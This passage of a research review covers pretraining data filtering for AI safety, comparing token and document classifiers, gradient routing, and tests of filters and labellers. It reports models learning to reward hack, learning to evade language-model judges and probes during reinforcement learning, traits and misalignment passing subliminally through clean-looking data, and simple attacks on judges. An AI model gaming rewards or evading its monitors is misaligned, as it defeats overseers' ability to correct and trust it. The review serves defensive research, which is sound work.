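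The token filter did better because medical text is scattered. According to the token classifier, only about 23% of documents contain no medical tokens, and in 37% more than a tenth of the tokens are medical. The other 40% each contain a little medical text. If a 1,000-token article on farming has 60 tokens about an infection that farmers can catch, a document classifier correctly labels it non-medical, so the article stays in the training data and the model learns from all 60. The document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical, so half of what it removed was harmless.

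A document classifier with a perfect F1 would still make both mistakes, because both decisions match the labels in its test set. Document and token scores measure different errors, and the token score is closer to what the model learns from.

The choice of threshold doesn't explain the result. Rathi and Radford varied the share of tokens filtered from 3% to 50% and trained a 521-million-parameter model at each setting. When the two methods reduced medical knowledge equally, the token filter consistently reduced biology knowledge less.

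### Improving and damaging the token classifier

Rathi and Radford reached their final classifier in several steps, changing the underlying language model at each step. The table gives F1 on two test sets. The first contains mostly academic papers, and the second contains only pages from FineWeb-Edu.

| Language model under the classifier | F1, mixed test set | F1, web pages |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-large, a general model with 395 million parameters | 0.794 | 0.812 |
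| Small model trained on FineWeb-Edu, 65 million | 0.808 | 0.834 |
| Two-way pair, 61 million each | 0.830 | 0.880 |
| The same, with more medical text in training | 0.834 | 0.877 |
| Two-way pair, 113 million | 0.844 | 0.885 |
| Two-way pair, 224 million | 0.856 | 0.894 |

They filtered the corpus with each of these classifiers and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the filtered data. Every classifier flagged exactly 20% of the tokens, so differences in threshold could not affect the comparison. Classifiers with higher scores generally produced models that were worse at medicine at the same level of ability in other areas. This is good evidence that accuracy predicts usefulness among token classifiers trained on the same labels. It doesn't extend to the choice between filtering tokens and filtering documents, where the option with the higher F1 worked less well.

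They also damaged the best classifier on purpose by flipping a share r of its decisions at random. The classifier disagreed with the Gemma-based labels on 11% of tokens before any flips, so its error rate became

0.11(1 − r) + 0.89r = 0.11 + 0.78r

Flipping one decision in ten raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%. The compute slowdown dropped sharply with the first few added errors and then levelled off.

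This pattern makes sense if the amount of medical text that gets through is what matters. Suppose a filter lets through 2% of medical tokens, and random flips raise that to 12%. The model then trains on six times as much medical text. If the filter already lets through 40%, a rise to 50% gives the model only 1.25 times as much. Small improvements in a classifier therefore help most when it is already good, which is also when they are hardest to measure with a test set.

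Rathi and Radford argue that a poor classifier can still be a good filter if the developer sets a threshold with very high recall. Such a filter removes nearly all the medical text and much of the harmless text, but a large enough model can learn the harmless subjects from what remains. In their experiment, as models grew, stricter thresholds brought them closer to the goal of predicting medical text poorly and general text well. But for models of a given size, stricter thresholds also made them worse at predicting both.

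The experiment supports using poor classifiers only indirectly, because it varied the threshold of the best classifier. A poor classifier would have to discard more harmless text to reach the same recall, and might discard most of a neighbouring subject.

Two further experiments tested labels that are easier to produce. In the first, Rathi and Radford gave every token the label of its whole sentence or document. Token classifiers trained on these labels were only slightly worse at finding medical tokens and filtered almost as well, though the gap in filtering grew with the size of the model trained on the filtered data. A team that has only document labels can therefore build a usable token filter.

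In the second, a classifier based on a 13-million-parameter language model labelled the training data for one based on the 224-million-parameter pair. The stronger token classifier outperformed its weak teacher, but the stronger document classifier was consistently worse than its teacher. One possible reason is that the 128,000 training documents provide one label each for the document classifier but millions of token labels, so errors in the token labels can average out more.

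The effect of filtering depends on when it starts as well as on the classifier. Filtering that began 40% of the way through training was about a tenth as effective as filtering from the beginning. Improving the classifier during a training run can't fully make up for the data the model has already been trained on.

Token filtering also made it easier to teach a model which questions to refuse. Rathi and Radford trained models to refuse health questions but answer other questions. The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. The model trained with document filtering refused other questions almost as often as health questions.

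### A keyword list with many false alarms

*Deep Ignorance* tested filters on a subject closer to real danger, using models with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 550 billion tokens. The filters were meant to remove the knowledge covered by WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The team had a language model extract specialist terms from about 15,000 scientific papers on that subject, and kept 6,178 that were common enough in those papers compared with general biology papers.

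The simpler filter removes every document that contains two or more listed terms. It removed 8.42% of documents from the main training stage and 9.36% from the final stage, which made up the last 50 billion tokens and included much more scientific text. The other filter passes these documents to a trained classifier, which can restore them. This reduced the share removed in the final stage to 4.96%.

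The table shows every combination the team tried. In the multiple-choice test, the model is shown all four options together. In the completion test it isn't, and its answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability. Guessing gives 25% on both. General ability is the average of four other tests.

| Main stage | Final stage | Weapons-related, multiple choice | Weapons-related, completion | General ability |
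|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keywords | Keywords | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keywords | Keywords and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

All four filters removed about the same amount of target knowledge. Models trained on the filtered data averaged between 29.9% and 31.0% on the two weapons-related tests, compared with 39.7% without a filter. Adding the classifier in the final stage raised general ability by 2.4 points, but nearly three quarters of this gain came from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. The classifier's benefit is therefore uncertain, although it kept almost half of the documents that the keywords would have removed in that stage.

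The keyword list scored poorly on most measures of standalone accuracy. On the team's broader test set, it had a precision of 44%, an F1 of 0.61 and an accuracy of 55%. A program that flagged nothing would have had an accuracy of 64%, because about 36% of the test documents were targets. But the list had a recall of 98%, and recall largely determines how much unwanted text remains, as the formula for filters predicts.

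How the team built the test set also affects these figures. The team included web pages that the list had already flagged, which a language model then sorted into targets and harmless pages. Each of these harmless pages necessarily counted as a false alarm. Without these pages, precision was 58%.

More worryingly for safety, every target page of this kind was certain to count as a success. A web page that explained the subject in ordinary words, without the listed terms, could not enter the test set by this route. The team also included target papers rewritten as lectures, exams and articles, but the 98% may still overstate recall on real web pages.

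Precision on the training corpus could be far lower than 44%. The list flagged about 69% of the harmless documents in the test set, many of which were biology papers, but only 8.4% of all documents in the main training stage. If 1% of all documents in that stage were real targets, precision would be about 12%. Even so, the filtering barely reduced general ability. EleutherAI, which led the work, concluded in its summary of *Deep Ignorance* that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much.

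The team applied the same preference to the classifier, which flagged any document scoring above 0.0105 instead of the usual 0.5. At 0.5, it would have removed only about 2% of documents in the final stage. The team chose these settings to avoid misses, and would not have chosen them based on F1 or accuracy.

The outcome test, WMDP-Bio, needed as much care as the classifier's test. Three language models all answered 405 of its 1,273 questions correctly from the answer choices alone, and always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. The multiple-choice results in the table exclude those 405 questions. If they had been included, part of a filtered model's score would have come from test-taking tricks that no filter could remove.

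Filtering also can't stop a model from using dangerous information that a user puts in the prompt. When the team supplied a scientific abstract containing the answer, the filtered models did almost as well as the unfiltered one. Even a perfect classifier would not fix this, because the information doesn't come from the training data.

### Choosing among six classifiers

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic compared six ways of finding text about weapons. Besides the finetuned and prompted language models, they tried a fast classifier that counts words and word pairs, and a list of names that warrant caution. Another method compared two language models, one specialised in weapons text, and flagged documents that the specialist predicted much better than the ordinary model did.

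The team used test scores to narrow down the options, but made the final choice based on training runs. The finetuned model alone did better than a two-step filter that also used the prompted model, even though the prompted model had higher test scores. The team also tried flagging documents that matched the list of names, but this brought no consistent benefit, perhaps because the finetuned model already caught most of the same documents.

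Chen and colleagues suggest that harm may be too subtle to define in a prompt, so a classifier that learns from labelled examples has an advantage. They didn't train any models on data filtered by word counting or by the specialist language model, so the study can't show whether those methods' scores predicted how useful they were for filtering.

With the chosen filter, the model's accuracy on weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the margin above chance fell by a third, from 8.7 to 5.8 points. Scores on ordinary subjects didn't drop significantly. Stricter thresholds mainly lowered scores in chemistry and biology, the subjects closest to the material being filtered out.

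Two thirds of the above-chance score therefore remained after filtering with a classifier that had an F1 of 0.94. Some of what remained may come from documents the classifier missed, and some from ordinary science knowledge or good guessing. The F1 doesn't show how much each contributed, and only missed documents would be a reason to build a better classifier.

### Filtering with nearly perfect labels

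Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested filtering in a setting where labelling errors are rare. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, they trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters on sequences of amino acids instead of words, and removed viral proteins from the training data. Public databases record which organism a protein comes from, so the team could select the viral proteins without training a classifier.

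Filtering had little effect on the models' performance on non-viral proteins. It changed their prediction error on these proteins by at most 0.008 nats (a unit of loss), while the increase on viral proteins was many times larger. The team also had the models estimate how mutations affect a protein, and measured how well the estimates correlated with laboratory results. On viral proteins, going from the smallest to the largest model raised this correlation by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. On non-viral proteins, it rose by 0.232 without filtering and by 0.231 with it.

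Removing more data had a limited additional effect. In models with 650 million parameters, a narrow filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, 0.11% of the data, and raised the error on viral proteins by 0.102 nats. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8% of the data, and raised the error by 0.161 nats. The effect also varied widely between viruses. In the largest model, retroviruses accounted for about 78% of the damage to language modelling among the families with enough test data.

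How much filtering harms a model's other abilities may depend on the subject removed. A model evidently learns little about other proteins from viral ones, and each viral protein is a separate item with a clear origin. Medicine and biology are harder to separate because they share vocabulary and often appear on the same page, which may be why Rathi and Radford's token filter slightly lowered scores in biology.

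In both studies, filtering had more effect on larger models. Filtered models still got better at the removed subject as they grew, but more slowly than unfiltered models did. A developer who wants to keep dangerous ability below a fixed level should therefore look at the filtered model's own score, not at the gap between filtered and unfiltered models or the compute slowdown.

Someone who has both the model and the missing data can also undo the filtering. Maiwald and colleagues restored the lost performance of their largest model with further training that cost less than $80. They estimate that one run of the fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50. *Deep Ignorance* predicts that the data will be the main obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. That obstacle hardly exists for viral proteins, because their sequences are public.

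### Training methods that tolerate missed labels

A missed document does damage because it can change any part of the model. Gradient routing is a training method that directs what the model learns about a hazardous subject into a small set of parameters, which the developer deletes afterwards. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, describe an improved version that treats three kinds of text differently:

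- Text labelled as hazardous updates only the reserved parameters.
- For text that is confidently labelled as harmless, the reserved parameters are switched off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- All other text, including any hazardous text that the classifier missed, updates the whole model as usual.

The method can tolerate hazardous documents the classifier misses because the reserved parameters become good at predicting hazardous text early in training. When the model later trains on an unlabelled hazardous document, it already relies on those parameters to predict the text, and most of the update goes to them too. Shilov and colleagues measured the updates and found that unlabelled hazardous text mainly changed the reserved parameters.

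For their first test, they trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish and treated Spanish as the hazardous subject. They measured leakage, which compares what the model learned from missed text with what an ordinary model would have learned:

leakage = Spanish text an ordinary model needs to reach the same Spanish loss / Spanish text that the classifier missed

In one run, the classifier missed 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was about 0.7% of the missed tokens. A filter's leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses.

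With a 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed at or below 2% even when the classifier missed 40% of the Spanish text. At 2% leakage, the model learns as much Spanish as it would from 0.8% of the Spanish text, so a labeller with 60% recall would limit what the model learns as much as a filter with 99.2% recall. Leakage also fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

The method makes the model somewhat worse at everything else. In a run where the classifier missed 1% of the Spanish text, the model predicted English about as well as an ordinary filtered model that had completed 80% of its training.

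A second test used real classifier errors. Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, using labels from Wikipedia's own topic classifier. One filter removed only the biology articles, and a stricter one also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. Gradient routing removed more biology knowledge than either filter and kept more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the strict one. It needed about 5% more compute than ordinary training to reach the same general performance. Restoring the biology knowledge took as much further training after gradient routing as it did after strict filtering.

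The original paper, *Gradient Routing* (2024), tested even less complete labels. For a model with 0.7 billion parameters, the only labels were a list of 20 tokens related to virology. Deleting the reserved parameters raised the loss by 0.182 on weapons-related biology text, even after some retraining on virology, and by 0.032 on ordinary web text. The difference remained when the loss was calculated without the 20 tokens. Used as a filter, the list would have missed nearly all the relevant text.

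These results come from small models, and most of them measure how well a model predicts text rather than what it can do. Spanish is also much easier to tell from English than dangerous biology is from useful biology, which probably helps the reserved parameters to specialise. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the approach to models with up to 5 billion parameters, with separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. Deleting a module gave results close to those of data filtering at every model size. One training run can serve users with different permissions, so the method needed about a fifth of the training required to make a separate filtered model for each of five groups.

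## Filtering out bad behaviour when the labels are correct

A filter can classify every example correctly and still leave data that teaches the behaviour it was meant to prevent. Its labels describe what an example contains, such as whether a program cheats on its tests, but a model's behaviour depends on how training on the example affects it. When Rathi and Radford removed medical text, the content of the examples matched their effect on the model well enough for the filter to work. Content and effect seem to match less well when the target is a habit or preference, because a model can learn those from text that doesn't display them.

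### Honest answers that taught a model to cheat

Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, tried to produce this failure. They gave GPT-4o-mini simple programming problems in which one of the test cases was wrong. One problem was to find the smallest of three numbers, and a test gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. A program can pass such a test only by treating that input as a special case, which the researchers counted as a hack.

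To collect training data, Azarbal and colleagues told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution, and it then hacked 28% of the time. They sampled ten answers to each problem and used a language model to label them. They then selected honest answers where they could and removed any remaining hacks. Azarbal also checked many of the answers by hand and removed two or three hacks that the language model had missed. The final set had 146 answers, all honest.

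The team then finetuned GPT-4o-mini on these answers. When the training examples included the original instruction to pass the tests, the model hacked less than before on new problems of the same kind. It hacked significantly more than before when the team left the instruction out of the examples, a change they call recontextualisation.

The likely cause is the reasoning the model wrote before each answer, which the filter did not judge. Half of these texts mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them and 20% pointed out that one was wrong. In the three-number problem, the model considered adding a condition to get around the wrong test, then wrote the correct function. Such reasoning is a response to the instruction, so when the training examples omit the instruction, the model learns to think about passing tests whenever it sees a programming problem. This apparently encouraged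 hacking more than the honest answers discouraged it.

In the other OpenAI models trained on the same data, leaving out the instruction also led to more hacking than keeping it. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. The team did not train a model on the answers without the reasoning, which would have tested the explanation most directly. In the comments on the post, Azarbal guessed that halving the mentions of tests would reduce the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and by 70% in the other models.

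The post also reports that training on honest answers without the instruction produced nearly as much hacking as training only on hacks. That comparison slightly exaggerates the effect, because the hack examples kept the instruction, so the model could learn to hack mainly when told to. Training on hacks without the instruction produced the most hacking. The experiment covers one small coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and the team doubts that this mechanism explains reward hacking in leading models.

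Removing hacks can also work. *Countdown-Code* (2026) removed every hacking example from a Qwen model's finetuning data, and the model's hacking rate stayed near zero during later reinforcement learning. Azarbal and colleagues used answers from a model that had been told to hack, so theirs is probably an unusually hard case.

Changing the prompt could presumably also reduce hacking, for example if the answers were generated with a prompt that discouraged it. Azarbal and colleagues later proposed recontextualisation as a remedy, and *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) lists it among earlier mitigations.

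### Screening answers during reinforcement learning

Screening is harder in reinforcement learning because the model keeps writing new answers. Wong and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems that it could cheat on by redefining the function that runs the tests. Without a detector, the model learned to cheat in every run, even though nobody prompted it to.

The team tried two kinds of detector. One was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, which the team trained on data from other tasks. The other was a much larger language model that judged the finished answer. Whenever a detector flagged an answer, the reward dropped by as much as a correct program would earn.

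The paper's reward figures show how good a detector has to be. A program that passes the tests earns 3 points, any program that compiles earns 0.5, and the penalty is 3. Suppose a detector is right about 90% of both cheating and honest answers, and honest attempts succeed 35% of the time. The average rewards are

cheating: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

honest attempt: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

Honesty therefore scores higher on average. With a detector that is right 70% of the time, cheating scores higher, averaging 1.4 points against 0.65 for honesty. Before penalties, cheating scores 1.95 points more than an honest attempt, so the penalty of 3 outweighs the advantage only if J, the detector's recall minus its false-positive rate, is above 0.65. A detector that flags 5% of honest answers needs a recall above 70%, and must maintain it as the model's ways of cheating change.

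In practice, most runs with either detector still ended in cheating. Wong and colleagues also simulated detectors by flipping some of the true labels at random. These generally worked at least as well as real detectors of similar or higher accuracy, because the model being trained could not learn to trigger random errors. It did learn to exploit the errors of the language-model detector. The share of cheating answers with an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%, and the share that printed labelled test cases rose from 5% to 21%. With the probe, the model first shifted towards ways of cheating that the probe already missed. Its internal activity later changed in ways that lowered the probe's scores.

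Accuracy before training was a poor predictor of which detector would work. Four language-model judges scored about the same on a fixed test, but the more capable ones generally lost less accuracy during training. When the Qwen model learned to evade one judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges it had never trained against fell by 30% to 34%. Adding a second judge would therefore be only a partial safeguard.

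A developer can drop flagged answers from training instead of penalising them. This stopped the Qwen model from shifting its internal activity away from the probe, but it still learned to cheat in ways the probe missed. Dropping answers brought no benefit when the language model was the detector.

Wong and colleagues had more success on two other tasks after they lowered the detectors' thresholds, used easier problems and chose a stronger judge. In medical chats, the model could gain reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong guess, and this wrongful agreement fell to the level of a model trained without that loophole. In biographies, the model could gain reward by inventing facts. The stronger judge stopped the inventions, but the probe had little effect. The probe's recall was 68% on its own dataset but only about 30% on the inventions that appeared during training.

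*RH-Detect* (2026) tests detectors more broadly, on a benchmark that combines parts of eleven public datasets. Language models used as detectors without further training had AUCs between 0.817 and 0.962. The four strongest were less accurate on two datasets in which an agent uses tools over many steps. These scores come from fixed records, so they probably overstate how well the detectors would do against a model that is learning to avoid detection.

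### Traits that pass through clean data

Azarbal and colleagues' filter left reasoning in the training data that a careful reader could have found suspicious. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from examples that look entirely unrelated to that trait.

Cloud and colleagues introduced subliminal learning in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. A program discards any continuation that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers. The researchers then train a fresh copy of the same base model on the rest, without the instruction about cats, and ask it for its favourite animal.

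*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that, in Cloud and colleagues' experiments, students of a teacher model that preferred owls chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Misaligned teachers also passed on their misalignment, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

Gisler and colleagues tested whether the effect persists when the teacher only rephrases other people's text. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on subjects such as microscopes and software. A language model scored how faithful each paraphrase was, and the team kept only those that scored above 0.95 out of 1 and contained no words related to the animal. A second language model rechecked samples of the paraphrases accepted when the animal was a dolphin or an eagle, and rejected only about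 2%.

After training on 10,000 of these paraphrases, students preferred dolphins 19.1 points more often than students of a neutral teacher did, and eagles 11.1 points more often. The gains for elephants and wolves were under three points, and the difference for owls was not statistically significant. Paraphrases of sentences hostile to the animal had about the same effect. For example, when a teacher that loved dolphins paraphrased claims like "dolphins are vicious bullies", its students' preference for dolphins rose by 18.1 points.

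A more accurate filter would not have helped much, because nearly all the paraphrases were faithful. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that the trait can lie in the statistics of the whole dataset. They replaced every number in the training lists with a random draw that preserved only how often the biased teacher began a list with each number. These lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in three small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. No single list is a bad example, so a classifier that judges one example at a time can't detect the trait.

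Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain how numbers can affect a preference for animals. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a roughly constant direction, called a steering vector:

v = average of [activity with the instruction − activity with a neutral instruction]

The shift changes what the teacher writes about animals and, for no meaningful reason, which numbers it picks. A student with the same internal structure can imitate those numbers by learning a similar shift, which also makes it favour cats. When the researchers removed the direction of this shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the students acquired almost none of the preference.

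The same direction has different effects in a different model, which would explain why the teacher and student usually need to share a base model. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a teacher trained to count letters improved its student's counting through answers to unrelated questions, but a student from another base model scored 9.5%, about the same as its control's 9.3%.

Tang and colleagues found that sharing a base model is not strictly necessary. They trained students with many settings and counted how many preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student.

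| What differs between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Order of the pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Starting weights and order of the data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Using a teacher from another model family therefore reduces the risk a great deal without removing it.

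The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues used a Qwen student's default system prompt while training it on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves. When they tested the student with the same prompt, it mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about favourite animals. With an empty prompt it did so in 12.9%, compared with 8.9% before training. The strength of the effect also depended on the size of the small set of added parameters they trained, and the effect disappeared when they trained the whole model. Tang and colleagues found the effect when training a whole Pythia model, however, so training the whole model doesn't reliably prevent it either.

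A trait can even pass through a judge's scores. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small student models write invented syllables or numbers and rewarded them with scores from a judge that preferred one animal. The judge was a copy of the student's base model, and the student never saw the judge's writing. Of 48 combinations of model, judge, type of text and animals, 17 showed a statistically clear shift towards the judge's preferred animal. The shifts were small, and they detected none when the judge came from the other model family instead.

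### Removing toxic text

Toxicity filters can harm a model even if they remove exactly the right documents. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 finding by Longpre and colleagues that filtering toxic text out of pretraining data made models worse at recognising toxicity and at answering questions in most subject areas. Li and colleagues asked whether this filtering also makes a model harder to correct later.

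They trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. The posts made up 0% to 25% of the data, depending on the model. They then tried several ways of reducing toxicity, including steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxic text. The table gives average toxicity, from 0 to 100, on Toxigen, a set of prompts about demographic groups.

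| Treatment after pretraining | Clean data only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Finetuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on ranked pairs of answers (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without treatment, the model trained with 4chan data was more toxic, but every treatment left it less toxic than the model trained on clean data. A developer who tested only the untreated models would conclude that filtering had worked. With steering, toxicity was lowest when around 10% of the training data came from 4chan, and it rose again with larger shares.

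Li and colleagues' explanation is that a model with little toxic training data has no clear internal representation of toxicity. A model represents features of text as directions, and with more features than dimensions some directions must overlap. They define the entanglement of feature i as

E = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j

where each v is a direction of length 1. If toxicity overlaps heavily with harmless features, steering away from it also damages those. In a toy model, a rare feature became less entangled as the researchers added more data about it. In the larger models, simple classifiers reading the internal activity also recognised toxicity slightly better after training on 4chan.

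The advantage is less clear when we account for the side effects of steering. Strong steering raised the prediction error on ordinary text from 2.62 to 3.23 in the model trained with 4chan data, but only from 2.60 to 2.88 in the clean model. It is fairer to compare medium steering of the 4chan model with strong steering of the clean model, because their errors are similar (2.85 and 2.88). In that comparison, the 4chan model was still far less toxic on Toxigen (8.2 against 19.8), but slightly more toxic on a second set of prompts (14.3 against 13.3). The benefit may therefore depend on the kind of toxicity. The models were also small, and their training data included only about 20 billion tokens of clean text.

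Rathi and Radford found no such drawback when they removed medical content from the training data token by token. Their model learned to refuse health questions more reliably than an unfiltered one. They suggest that refusing a removed subject is easier than recognising toxicity, because the model only has to tell familiar text from unfamiliar. The words in a toxic sentence also appear in harmless text, so the model has to recognise how the writer uses them.

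Two further results fit this explanation. Simple classifiers applied to the filtered models' internal activity could separate medical from other tokens almost as well as in unfiltered models, but they were poor at separating neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore train such a model to refuse all medical questions, but would struggle to make it refuse one branch of medicine and answer questions on another. A filtered model that still received medical tokens as context, but wasn't trained to predict them, refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. Document filtering leaves scattered medical passages in the data, which may make familiar and unfamiliar text harder to tell apart and explain why models filtered this way refused less precisely.

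### Scoring examples by their effect on the model

If an example's content is a poor guide to its effect on a model, a developer can try to estimate its influence directly, by calculating how training on it would change a chosen behaviour. Rathi and Radford cite work by Grosse and colleagues (2023) in which estimated influence varied substantially between tokens in the same document, so even a correct label for a whole document can hide large differences in influence within it.

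Kim and Choi use a calculation of this kind for their judges. For each answer c, they compute k(c), which measures how much the answer's probability rises when the student moves towards preferring the judge's animal. A training step that makes the answer more likely also moves the preference, in proportion to k(c). For one small step,

change in preference ≈ step size × sum of [advantage of c × k(c)]

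where the advantage comes from the judge's scores, as in GRPO. Suppose one list of syllables has an advantage of 1 and a k of 0.2, and another has an advantage of −1 and a k of −0.1. The sum is 0.3, so the student moves towards the judge's animal although neither list mentions it.

Before training, Kim and Choi measured how strongly the difference between two judges' scores correlated with k. Where the correlation was close to zero, they detected no transfer, and where transfer occurred, it began in the predicted direction. But a higher correlation didn't always mean more transfer. One combination with a correlation of 0.24 showed none, while another with only 0.06 showed one of the clearer shifts. The correlation therefore seems more useful for ruling out transfer than for predicting its size. It also helped predict where judges that gave higher scores to rude, harsh or persuasive answers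 would affect the student's answers.

Steering vectors were better predictors in Blank and colleagues' experiments. For 16 animals, they added the teacher's vector to an untrained Qwen model and measured how often it then named the animal. This rate had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the preference that students later acquired from the numbers. Students acquired no preference for the four animals with a rate of zero. Peacocks were an exception. The vector worked well, but students acquired the preference only after ten passes through the data instead of two.

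Tang and colleagues found a similar correlation in Pythia, but it was no longer detectable once they accounted for how strongly the teacher preferred the animal. Testing the teacher would take less work and might predict as much. But that test would have missed a difference between students in another of their experiments, where teachers learned a preference from synthetic documents. The teachers were about equally biased whether the statements of preference came at the start or the end of each document, but students acquired much less of the bias when their teacher's documents had the statements at the start.

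Persona vectors are steering vectors for character traits, and a developer can score an example by how far it moves a model's activity along one. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that these vectors exist within the first 0.22% of OLMo-3's pretraining and still largely work for steering the finished model. A developer could therefore compute them early enough to score most of the pretraining data. But the study only tests whether the vectors steer a model, not whether scores based on them predict what a model learns from the data.

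Logit-Linear Selection scores data by how closely it agrees with a model that has been told to show a trait. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the method selects from existing preference data instead of having a teacher model write new text. Tang and colleagues cite the work that introduced the method as evidence that preferences can pass between model families through filtered text. A developer could presumably use the same scores to find and remove examples that could pass on a trait, but an attacker could use them to assemble a dataset that passes every check of its content.

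## How to test a filter or labeller for safety-relevant training

The classifier tests that take the fewest resources are also the least informative about how the trained model will behave. A team should therefore start with decisions and checks that need no training run, use them to drop weak candidates, and do training runs only for the few that remain.

### Deciding what each error costs

Before looking at any scores, the team should write down the outcome it wants in the trained model and what it would give up to get it. The goal should set limits on the model's performance, for example at most 30% on a test of weapons knowledge and at most one point lost in chemistry, rather than only describe the data, as "remove text about weapons" does. Without such limits, a team can't tell when a classifier is good enough, and it may choose whichever measure makes its existing classifier look best.

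The costs also determine the threshold. Suppose a missed document does c times as much harm as losing a good one, and the classifier gives a document a probability q of being a target. Dropping the document is the better choice if q × c is greater than 1 − q, which means

q > 1 / (1 + c)

If a miss is as bad as losing one good document, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is as bad as losing 13 good documents, which is the break-even point between filters A and B in the earlier example, the threshold is 0.07. *Deep Ignorance* uses a threshold of 0.0105, which amounts to treating a miss as about 94 times as bad as losing a good document.

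This works only if q is the true probability in the crawl, and it often isn't. A classifier trained on equal numbers of targets and other documents gives scores that are too high where targets are rare. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 on the balanced data. In a crawl with 1% targets, those odds fall to 9 × 1/99, a probability of about 8%. The team should make this correction before applying the formula.

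At this stage c is a guess. The training runs described below can replace it with a measurement.

### Using test scores as a first screen

A team may have dozens of candidates, counting different designs, sizes and prompts, and it can score them all in an afternoon. Test scores are good for rejecting the weak ones. If a filter catches only 40% of targets at any threshold the team can accept, most of the dangerous text will stay in the training data, and the team doesn't need a training run to know that.

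Scores are less useful for choosing among strong candidates. Gupta and Joshi cite a maths verifier that was far more accurate than a rule-based one but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. They also cite a checklist-based judge that scored lower than specialised reward models on a standard test but trained better language models. It is therefore sensible to keep every candidate that scores within a few points of the best, and to make sure they don't all share one design.

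A test score is enough to choose between two classifiers that share a design and a set of labels, if one scores clearly higher. It is also enough when mistakes do little harm, as with ordinary web junk, or when later training on correct labels will repair the damage. If the aim is only to keep certain items, such as private medical records, out of a dataset, recall is the outcome that matters, and there is no further effect on the model to measure. The score is not enough when the classifier supplies rewards, when it targets a habit rather than a subject, or when the few items it misses could teach a dangerous skill.

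### Auditing the errors

The next step is to read the errors and sort the misses by language, source, format and subject, and the false alarms by neighbouring subject, because overall rates can hide errors that cluster in one group. The test documents have to come from the data that the classifier will filter, because a substitute can be misleading, as Anthropic's synthetic exam answers were.

With verifiers, this kind of audit can lead directly to repairs. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, which found that 38.5% were correct. Most of these correct answers were in an unexpected language, format or notation. In another case, researchers checked 16 sampled programs per task to find test suites that passed faulty code. Repairing the 18 worst suites removed about half of the wrongly rewarded programs.

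A verifier that is itself a language model also needs to be tested with deliberate attacks. Some judges have marked a single colon as a correct answer. Stock openings such as "Thought process:" raised the average false-positive rate of one 70-billion-parameter judge to 80.6%.

### Why high recall is hard to certify

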